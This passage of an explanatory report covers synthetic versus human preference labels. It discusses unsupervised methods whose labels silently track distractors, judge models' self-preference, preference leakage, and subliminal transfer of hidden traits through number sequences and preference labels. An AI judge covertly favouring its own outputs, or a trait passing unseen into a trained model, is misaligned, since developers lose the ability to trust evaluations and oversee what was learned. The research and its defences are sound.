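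Two other datasets had naturally occurring distractors. LIAR contains claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an uncorrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a claim was left-wing, every method's labels mostly followed political leaning, as they should. But when the prompt asked whether the claim was factually correct, the labels still matched political leaning better than accuracy for every method except combinations of many probes.

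When the prompt asked which news-site comments in Civil Comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness. The exception matters because bootstrapping is the most similar of these methods to ICM. However, bootstrapping failed on the political claims.

Lack of knowledge may explain part of the LIAR result. An 8-billion-parameter model can often predict which party would make a claim even when it lacks the information to judge whether the claim is true. But this can't explain the whole result, because some combinations of probes on the same model's activations recovered accuracy better than they recovered political leaning.

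### Unbalanced data

Many unsupervised methods work best when about half the examples are true. In the bootstrapping procedure of Shrivastava and colleagues, for instance, half the examples in each prompt are labeled "true" and half "false". Suppose a developer uses this procedure to look for malicious code in a pool of 512 programs, 99% of them safe. The pool contains about five malicious programs, so if a prompt labels 16 programs as malicious, at least 11 of those labels must be wrong.

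Canavan and colleagues tested a similar case with sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences carried out an ordinary task, and others downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation, which doesn't use those examples, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

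In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that scores were already low with balanced data because of salient features such as answer length.

The results on maths were less predictable. When every training solution was correct, the CCS probes and the simpler ones did significantly worse, as the researchers expected. These methods subtract the average activations for "Yes" and "No" separately before training, so if "Yes" is always right, the subtraction should remove the difference the probe needs. The same should happen when every solution is wrong, but there the probes did as well as with balanced data, or better, which the researchers describe as surprising.

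Preference pairs avoid the simplest form of this problem because exactly one of the two statements about each pair is true. But a dataset balanced in this way can still contain very few pairs that test a particular concern. If only one pair in a hundred involves a deceptive answer, labels based on helpfulness but not honesty will look coherent on the other 99.

### Questions without a right answer

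Some questions have no correct answer for a model to find, and a good judge should give them scores near the middle. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from within the maths problems:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all scores)

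Suppose maths and politics questions have the same average score. If the variance is 9 for maths and 1 for politics, an equal mixture has a variance of 5. Maths contributes 4.5 of that, so relative confidence is 90%. If both variances are 9, relative confidence is 50%, meaning the method is as decisive about politics as about maths.

Every method that used no labels for the task scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. These experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, so the result isn't limited to very small models. Canavan and colleagues report that CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics, while bootstrapping judged the maths well but marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. The bootstrapped labels were coherent because the single rule "liberal answers are correct" makes every political label easy to predict from the others.

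The researchers note that mixing school maths with politics is unrealistic, and that the sharp difference between the two sets misled some of the methods. The prompt also asked whether each claim was true, without suggesting that it might be neither true nor false. A probe trained on human labels, with political claims set halfway between true and false, did much better, so the model's activations contained the distinction but the unsupervised methods failed to extract it.

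Human annotators also give confident answers to questions of taste, but when several people label the same pair, any disagreement shows that the question is contested. A bootstrapped set of labels may not contain that information.

### Two partial remedies

One remedy is to combine many probes, since truth may be only the second or tenth most salient concept in the data. Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes. In one version, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise.

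The other remedy uses labels for easy examples to point the method toward truth. The researchers trained some probes on both the CCS loss and the labelled number comparisons. They also combined the two remedies by giving more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons.

Neither remedy worked reliably. Combining the simpler probes, which follow the main directions in the activations, avoided the political distractor on LIAR but not the toxicity distractor on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, one combination weighted by easy examples became less accurate on the maths. Using easy examples alone worked best on the malicious commands, but only with the larger model. An earlier technique, which adjusts for clusters in the activations, made no appreciable difference when the prompt included a professor's opinion.

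These results overstate how well the unsupervised probes would work without labels. A probe divides statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, and the researchers chose whichever assignment better matched the correct labels. A developer without labels could divide the statements correctly and still reward the false ones.

### Failures that stay silent

Canavan and colleagues could identify all these failures because they had the correct answers. Unsupervised methods are most useful when nobody has those answers, such as when detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The researchers warn that in such cases a method's inadequacy could "remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

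The coherence score wouldn't reveal the problem, since labels that consistently track political leaning can score very well. Agreement between methods isn't much of a safeguard either. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and a simpler probe made similar predictions, so the same distractor can cause errors in both.

Even a method that starts well can get worse without anyone noticing. Qiu and colleagues ran a coherence search on school maths problems with a small Llama chat model. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 45.9% and came at about the halfway point. Part of that gap is chance, because picking the best of 40 noisy scores favours lucky ones. But the search sometimes collapsed in preliminary runs, and the researchers suspect it had moved toward highly coherent but inaccurate answers.

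### Can people write the principle and check the result?

Wen and colleagues propose having people write a constitution, using ICM to label which response follows each principle better, and having people check that the model interprets the principles as intended. Their Claude 4 Sonnet experiment is some evidence for this, since the assistant trained without human labels tied even though the task description named only helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

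Writing the principle would probably solve the sun-poem problem, but in the tests on political claims and online comments, the prompts named the intended concept and most of the labels still followed another one. A larger model or a more detailed principle might do better. Canavan and colleagues ran those two tests only on an 8B model, and they didn't test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model on its labels.

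Prompted judges don't always stick to the criterion they are given either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that they often mix up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. People do this too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, included a check on matched scoring scales. In that check, no model's overall impression affected its separate scores more than it did for the worse of the human raters, though the study treats the question as open.

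Checking, the second half of the proposal, is more promising when people can judge the answers. On LIAR, where political leaning and accuracy are uncorrelated, a hundred labelled claims would quickly show that the model was judging the wrong thing. Real distractors are harder to catch because they usually correlate with the intended quality. Suppose the longer answer is more accurate in 90% of pairs. A judge that uses only length will be right on about 90 of 100 random pairs and seem excellent. A sample of 50 pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate would expose it, but someone would have to suspect length first to choose that sample.

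*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a judge with small edits. The verdict should change when an edit alters the quality the judge is meant to assess, and otherwise stay the same. This test could work on some answers that people can't fully judge, since a person who can't follow a whole proof may still know that reversing one inequality makes it wrong. Comparing a judge with existing human labels is a weaker test, since the study found that classifiers reading only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

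Labels are hardest to check on questions that people tend to get wrong, which is also where the strong form of the bet has the most to offer. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple elicitation methods may fail when a human belief is consistent, salient and mistaken. In the discussion under Wen and colleagues' post, a researcher mentoring follow-up work says an important test is a similar case, in which a model has learned both what people want to hear and that it is false. If the labels follow what people want to hear, the people checking them will approve the false labels.

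## Do model-generated labels inherit the biases of the model that made them?

Model-generated labels do inherit the biases of the model that made them, though some biases pass on far more strongly than others. Biases can reach an assistant through wrong labels, through faint patterns in the labels that are unrelated to quality, and through the reward model, which starts out as a language model with its own biases. Switching to human annotators removes the labeling model's errors and patterns, but not the reward model's biases.

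### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing a judge the same pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Length bias is a tendency to choose the longer response even when the extra text adds nothing. Researchers can measure it by comparing the judge's accuracy when the longer response is better with its accuracy when the shorter one is better.

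Self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own responses, is harder to measure because a strong model's responses often are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the time when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were objectively better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on problems that the judge had got wrong.

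One solution is to compare only answers of about equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer the same 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer and pairs from two other models, always in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer from another model both times. These are some of the results:

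| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the designated answer in both orders | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear leaning.

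The table also gives a rough idea of position bias. A judge that ignored order would choose the designated answer in about half of the pairs, so doubling the middle percentage estimates how often a judge's verdict stayed the same in both orders. The estimates are about 87% for LongCat, 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and 1% for Llama 3.2 3B. The smallest model therefore seems free of self-preference only because it almost never gave a consistent verdict. These pairs were close to ties, though, and order matters less when one answer is clearly better.

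Since models supplied the quality scores, a judge might also have favoured its own answer for a real merit that the scores missed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used a different control. The researchers replaced a judge's wrong answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured how much the judge's vote changed. They did this because a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than for the replacements. When the researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

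The remaining bias on AlpacaEval grew with the size of the judge. Among Qwen2.5 models, it was zero or slightly negative up to 3 billion parameters, then 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. This is one model family on one benchmark, but the trend is a concern for the strong form of the bet, which relies on larger generators being better judges.

Not all of the judge's biases reach the assistant. A reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't learn to favour whichever response came first. If the developer randomises the order, position bias only adds noise. Suppose order alone decides 30% of verdicts and the judge is right on 85% of the rest. Then 74.5% of the labels are correct, and the extra errors are random. Length bias can reach the assistant because the reward model can detect length in every response and learn to reward it.

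A judge model's self-preference can bias labels even when the assistant-in-training writes both responses. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes how judges tend to give higher scores to text that resembles their own output. Training on such labels would gradually make the assistant sound more like the judge.

### Preference leakage

A model may overrate an assistant that has learned to sound like it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, in which a judge favours assistants trained on data from itself or a related model.

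GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of two base models were fine-tuned on each set of answers. The same three models then judged these fine-tuned "students" against one another. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average win rate for GPT-4o's student is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini picks its own student 60% of the time, which is also 20% above that student's average. The leakage score is the mean of the two, 20%.

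With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The results for Qwen2.5 14B were similar. The score only detects differences between two judges, so a score near zero doesn't prove that they are fair. If GPT-4o and Llama have the same preferences, each will overrate the other's student as much as its own.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was a more distant relative of the data's author. These scores are for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

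| What the student learned from, and who judged it | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Written answers, judged by the model that wrote them | 23.6% |
| Written answers, judged by another model of the same series | 8.9% |
| Written answers, judged by an older series from the same developer | 2.8% |
| Preference labels, judged by the model that made them | 5.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to synthetic judgments. The student first learned from human-written demonstrations, then wrote two responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini chose between them. Training on these labels caused less than a quarter as much leakage as training on model-written answers, probably because the labelling model could only choose between responses in styles the student already produced.

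A score of 5.2% still means a judge puts its own student's win rate at about 52.6% when the average is 50%. Leakage alone could therefore explain a lead of two or three points for synthetic labels if the same model made the labels and graded the assistants, as GPT-4 did in some of the early comparisons.

The judges could recognise their students' answers no better than chance, so they weren't deliberately favouring them. But the answers contained distinctive features, because a small classifier could identify which of the three students had written each one with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems.

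### Subliminal learning

A style is visible in the text, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues short sequences of numbers. A student built from the same base model learns to imitate those sequences. When asked about animals, the student names owls, even though its training data contained only numbers.

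A simplified version of the theory shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student's initial weights be θ and the teacher's be θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and δ is proportional to

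δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student toward the teacher or, at worst, not at all, whether the inputs are number sequences or questions about owls. A student with different initial weights has a different J, so this guarantee disappears. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with independent starting points.

More recent experiments show that a shared starting point greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small base models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any of the comparison students, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students in this group.

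| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the trait passed through how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% remained in larger OLMo models.

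### Can a preference label carry a hidden trait?

A label contains much less information than a sequence of numbers, but many labels together can still carry a trait. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. An unbiased Qwen2.5 7B student wrote number sequences, and a second copy of the model, whose prompt said it loved a certain animal, acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much the prompt changed the judge's log probability for each sequence. The sequence with the largest increase became the winner of the pair, and the one with the smallest became the loser.

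They trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 96% of questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas.

Few developers label data this way, because subtracting the unbiased judge's score isolates the hidden trait. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more ordinary method, in which the judge compares two sequences and the researchers read the probabilities of its one-letter answers. When only the prompt biased the judge, the first student led on 0% to 34% of questions, which is the wrong direction. Judges that acquired the bias through training gave mixed results. Bias can transfer through preference labels, but the evidence is weak when a judge labels pairs in the usual way.

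Reinforcement learning can transmit a trait from a judge to a student model even when nothing is subtracted from the judge's log probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students with one to two billion parameters wrote lists of numbers or invented words. A copy of the same model that favoured one animal scored each list by the log probability it assigned to it. The preference transferred to the student in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, animals and type of list. When the researchers removed only the part of the scores that differed between judges with different favourite animals, the transfer disappeared.

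The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the student's actual answers changed in only two combinations. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers shifted some students' descriptions of themselves in that direction, by at most about one percentage point. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family, or from larger judges of either family. These judges had the trait too, but it led them to favour different lists, which didn't move the student in the same direction.

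Deliberately selecting data is more powerful. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary preference dataset that contained no Spanish. They scored each pair by how much telling a model to answer in Spanish raised its probability of giving the winning response relative to the losing one. A student model trained on only the highest-scoring pairs answered in Spanish, even when it came from a different model family than the model used for scoring.

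Their explanation is that almost every pair leans very slightly toward or away from any given behaviour, and training adds up the leanings. As with noise and bias, random pulls partly cancel while consistent ones accumulate. If each pair has a random pull of about 1 and a consistent pull of 0.01, both total about 100 after 10,000 pairs. After a million pairs, the consistent total is ten times the random one. A hidden leaning that has no effect in a small dataset could therefore matter in the very large ones that make synthetic labels attractive, although a generator's accidental leanings would usually be weaker than those of a deliberately selected dataset.

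Traits transfer most easily between models that share their initial weights, as a base model and an assistant built from it do. But an unmodified base model has no trait that the assistant's starting point lacks, so in the simplified theory δ is zero and there is nothing to transmit. A trait would have to come from what the developer adds to make the base model a judge, such as an expert persona, examples or tuning. None of these experiments tested a base model labelling responses for quality, so this possible advantage over chat models remains theoretical.

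### Values that come with the reward model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found biases that, unlike those described so far, don't depend on who made the labels. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-token answer. To make sense of the scores from about 60 variations of the question, they used two word lists from psychology. One contained words about agency, or individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", and the other words about communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

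Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). One developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love".

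The researchers traced the pattern back to the language models. Even the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, before any post-training, assigned probabilities to these words that differed in the same way. To compare larger models, they calculated

½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p and q are the probabilities that a Gemma and a Llama model assign to a word. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. In all 21 combinations of post-trained models, "Freedom" leaned toward Llama relative to "Love", and the gap generally widened as either model got larger. This trend applies to the language models' own probabilities. The researchers didn't train large reward models to see whether their gap also widens.

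They tested whether more preference data closes the gap by training small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the difference. That many pairs did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

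Neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is wrong, and one-word answers are a narrow test of values. But the result means that a developer who pays for human labels still gets a reward model with some of its base model's values. The assistant can inherit those values both from the reward model and from its own starting point, because the KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. This may have contributed to the tie in Wen and colleagues' Claude 4 Sonnet experiment. Both reward models had only 5,000 pairs to learn from, so they may have kept many of their shared base model's leanings, whichever labels they used.

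### Human labels that a reward model doesn't learn

A reward model can also disagree with the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reward model (435 million parameters) before and after training on 160,800 human-labelled pairs of responses from Anthropic. In 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. In 8% of pairs, it had agreed with the human label before training but disagreed afterwards.

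The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label which responses were helpful and harmless. Where its labels differed between the two responses, they matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times.

There are two possible explanations for this. The human labels on those pairs may be wrong, in which case the reward model ranked the pairs correctly, or the two models may share a bias that the human labels failed to correct. Revel and colleagues found some support for the first explanation, since the rejected responses in these pairs often had good qualities and many pairs were hard to tell apart. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the two responses in 73% of pairs across the whole dataset. The 26% figure is also unremarkable, because the reward models that Lee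 and colleagues trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness disagreed with held-out labels about as often.

Still, when two models agree with each other but not with a human label, a developer can't assume that the models are right. Filtering out such human labels as noise could remove the ones that would have corrected a bias the models share.

### How well do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy for position bias is to ask the judge for each verdict in both orders and average the two. This requires a second query, but it raised accuracy by about five points for the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested. It doesn't correct biases toward length or style, because the responses' length and style are the same in both orders.

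Written criteria moderately reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with a large bias. A reduction of that size would lower LongCat's 31-point lead for its own answers to about 21 points.

Li and colleagues compared several remedies on pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, the judge. They counted how often the judge wrongly preferred the student's response when people preferred the other one, then subtracted the rate of the opposite mistake:

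| Remedy | Remaining bias, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A debiasing prompt | 18.3 |
| Paraphrasing the responses | 18.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Adjusting the scores using a held-out set of examples | 7.3 |

Telling a judge to be fair did not make it fairer. Reasoning helped a little, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. But Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit once they controlled for question difficulty. Adjusting the scores worked best. This requires measuring the judge's bias on a separate set of examples, so it can only correct bias that appears in those examples.

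Another option is to use judges from several families. Leakage fell from 23.6% to 2.8% when an older series from the same developer did the grading, although weaker judges may also give noisier verdicts, which alone would lower the leakage score. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one family of models for evaluation, but warns that different families are trained on much of the same text and may still share biases.

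The 0.25 correlation between models' errors in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a sense of how much a panel could help. If k judges have equally large errors and every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is this fraction of a single judge's:

(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

With ρ at 0.25, three judges cut the variance in half, and ten cut it to about a third. The variance never falls below a quarter, however many judges the developer adds. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few judges, and adding more can't remove the error that all the models share.

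Human audits are the most direct check on that shared error, but they can miss hidden traits. An auditor who reads the Spanish-inducing dataset one pair at a time will find nothing wrong with it. Testing the finished assistant is more likely to reveal the problem. Automated tools may also help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a prompt that would explain the pattern in a preference dataset. On pairs selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, it recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge's scores for a list of named traits before training, but this only works for traits that someone thinks to list.

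### Are the biases in human labels any smaller?

Length bias seems to be about the same size in human and AI labels. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, adjusting for length cut the win rate against the starting model by 12 points, whether the trained model had learned from human or AI labels. Human raters also favour confident language, even when it hides factual errors.

Self-preference and preference leakage have no direct equivalent in human labels, because annotators didn't write the responses or serve as teacher models for the assistants. But the leakage that passes through labels is small, and the score measures how a related judge grades an assistant rather than the assistant's quality. A developer can avoid most of that distortion if people or an unrelated model grade the finished assistant, which takes far fewer judgments than relabelling the training data.

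## Does mixing human and synthetic judgments work better than either alone?

Mixing human and synthetic judgments works better than using either alone when people show the model what standard to apply, or when they correct the synthetic labels most likely to be wrong. Putting both kinds of data into one training set has usually done worse than using the better kind alone.

### Splitting a budget

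Most earlier comparisons used equal numbers of human and synthetic labels, which ignores the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead gave each source the same budget. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic one at about one cent for helpfulness or two cents for summaries. A Llama-based assistant with 8 billion parameters wrote the synthetic prompts and responses, and Qwen3 32B chose the better response by majority vote over 32 judgments. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then on the pairs themselves.

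For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. At every budget up to that amount, the synthetic pairs worked at least as well as any human source. But most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, and Olmo 3 7B's win rate even fell from 87.6% to 79.4% as spending rose to $1,000. HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, helped little at those budgets, but results kept improving as more of it was used. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, though human data never matched synthetic data on summaries.

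The researchers then spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human pairs. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that, for helpfulness, 5% of the money bought about 64,000 of them, while the other 95% bought 9,500 human pairs. Almost every mixture did worse on average than the better source alone. With the mixtures, Llama 3.1 8B's summaries beat reference summaries in 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with the best synthetic set.

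These mixtures contained at least 95% as many human pairs as the human-only set, so adding synthetic pairs seems to have made the results worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that each source diluted the other. The human-labelled summaries also differed in style from the synthetic set, often lacking a final full stop. Because the models imitated the preferred responses, the experiment compares whole datasets and can't isolate the quality of the judgments.

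### Using human labels to guide synthetic ones

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to decide which synthetic labels to trust. The team, from the company Skywork AI, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Models had written prompts or responses for more than 99% of them. In the first stage, the researchers repeated this process eight times:

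1. Language models write notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good response should do.
2. Annotators correct the notes for some pairs and choose the better response. These choices are the gold labels.
3. The researchers train a reward model on labels from language models, called silver labels, and test it on the gold ones.
4. They search the remaining pairs for ones similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
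5. Several language models label the pairs found, with similar gold-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Their combined verdict becomes a new silver label.

The search in step 4 collects eight similar pairs for every mistake the reward model makes. When the model is right, the search collects 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct choice. A more confident correct answer therefore adds fewer pairs, with one at p = 0.9 and four at p = 0.55.

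This stage covered about a million pairs, and the second extended the process to the rest without new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model only on the human-verified pairs. A pair could keep its original label if this model agreed with it and either the main reward model or the language models did too. If the main reward model disagreed with a label, the language models judged the pair again, using gold examples as before.

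The two stages left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 88.6, which suggests that many of the public labels were backwards.

Training against the new reward model also produced a better assistant. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after this training, compared with 34.4 after training against the better of two older reward models from the same company.

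### Was it the people, the models or the quantity?

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. These are the reward model's average scores during the first stage:

| Training pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
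| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, a reward model trained with 12 million additional unfiltered pairs did not beat the one trained only on the small starting set. Training on 290,000 filtered pairs was enough to beat the previous best open model.

Reversing the labels of the rejected pairs added four points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, so the models alone apparently couldn't tell which labels were backwards.

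A separate test of a single round gave similar results. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points.

The study also found that all the project's language models, acting together as one judge, averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the reward model trained on 26 million pairs. They beat all the new reward models on two benchmarks that focus on correctness. This complicates the conclusion above, because if models can judge that well, it's odd that filtering by models alone helped so little.

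The large advantage of human guidance may partly reflect the weaker models available as judges early in the project. Liu and colleagues added stronger models, some with web search, only in the final stage, and couldn't afford to run fully automatic filtering with the latest reasoning models. The advantage could be smaller in a rerun with models from late 2026.

### Human labels made with a model's help

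The gold labels already mixed human and machine judgment. Annotators could use search engines and language models, but they could not leave the decision entirely to a model. For coding questions, they had a model run the code.

Most of the benefit of human filtering depended on this help from models. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators had the model-written notes, and to 74.2 when they had the full set of tools.

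The researchers also measured how often other methods reproduced the gold labels:

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model assistance | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Models guided by examples matched the gold labels more often than unassisted people did. But the examples and the gold labels came from the same process, so the models may have matched partly because they learned one team's rules. Annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better. The method therefore favours clear preferences, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss minority ones.

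### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

A cheaper design has a model label everything and asks people to check only the labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the result. They then calculated, for each pair,

score of the response GPT-4o chose − score of the response it rejected

Suppose GPT-4o chose A, but the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.9, a difference of −0.7. The label is suspect because it contradicts the pattern the reward model learned from thousands of other labels.

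People label some of the pairs that score low on this measure. The researchers reverse the labels with the most negative scores without human review. They train the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on GPT-4o's most reliable labels. After a few rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

People labelled the equivalent of 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data and 7% in a set of Reddit summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained assistants with the starting model:

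| Labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels on the suspect pairs helped much more than the same number on random pairs. How the human labels entered the training also mattered. The full method repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful synthetic ones. On the dialogue data, five rounds of it raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%). This may be another reason the simple mixtures of Banerjee and colleagues failed.

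The savings could be smaller with ordinary annotators. Accuracy near 90% is much higher than the 72% to 76% that Lee and colleagues' reward models reached on held-out human labels from Anthropic's data. So the labels Xu and colleagues treated as human judgment were probably more consistent than ordinary crowd labels, which would make each correction more valuable.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides work among fast language models, slower reasoning models and human experts. It routes each item by comparing its uncertainty with two thresholds, which are set so that the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. The method cut annotation costs by 78.51% on common benchmarks. Those were general labelling tasks, and the guarantee is harder to apply to preferences because counting errors requires a correct answer.

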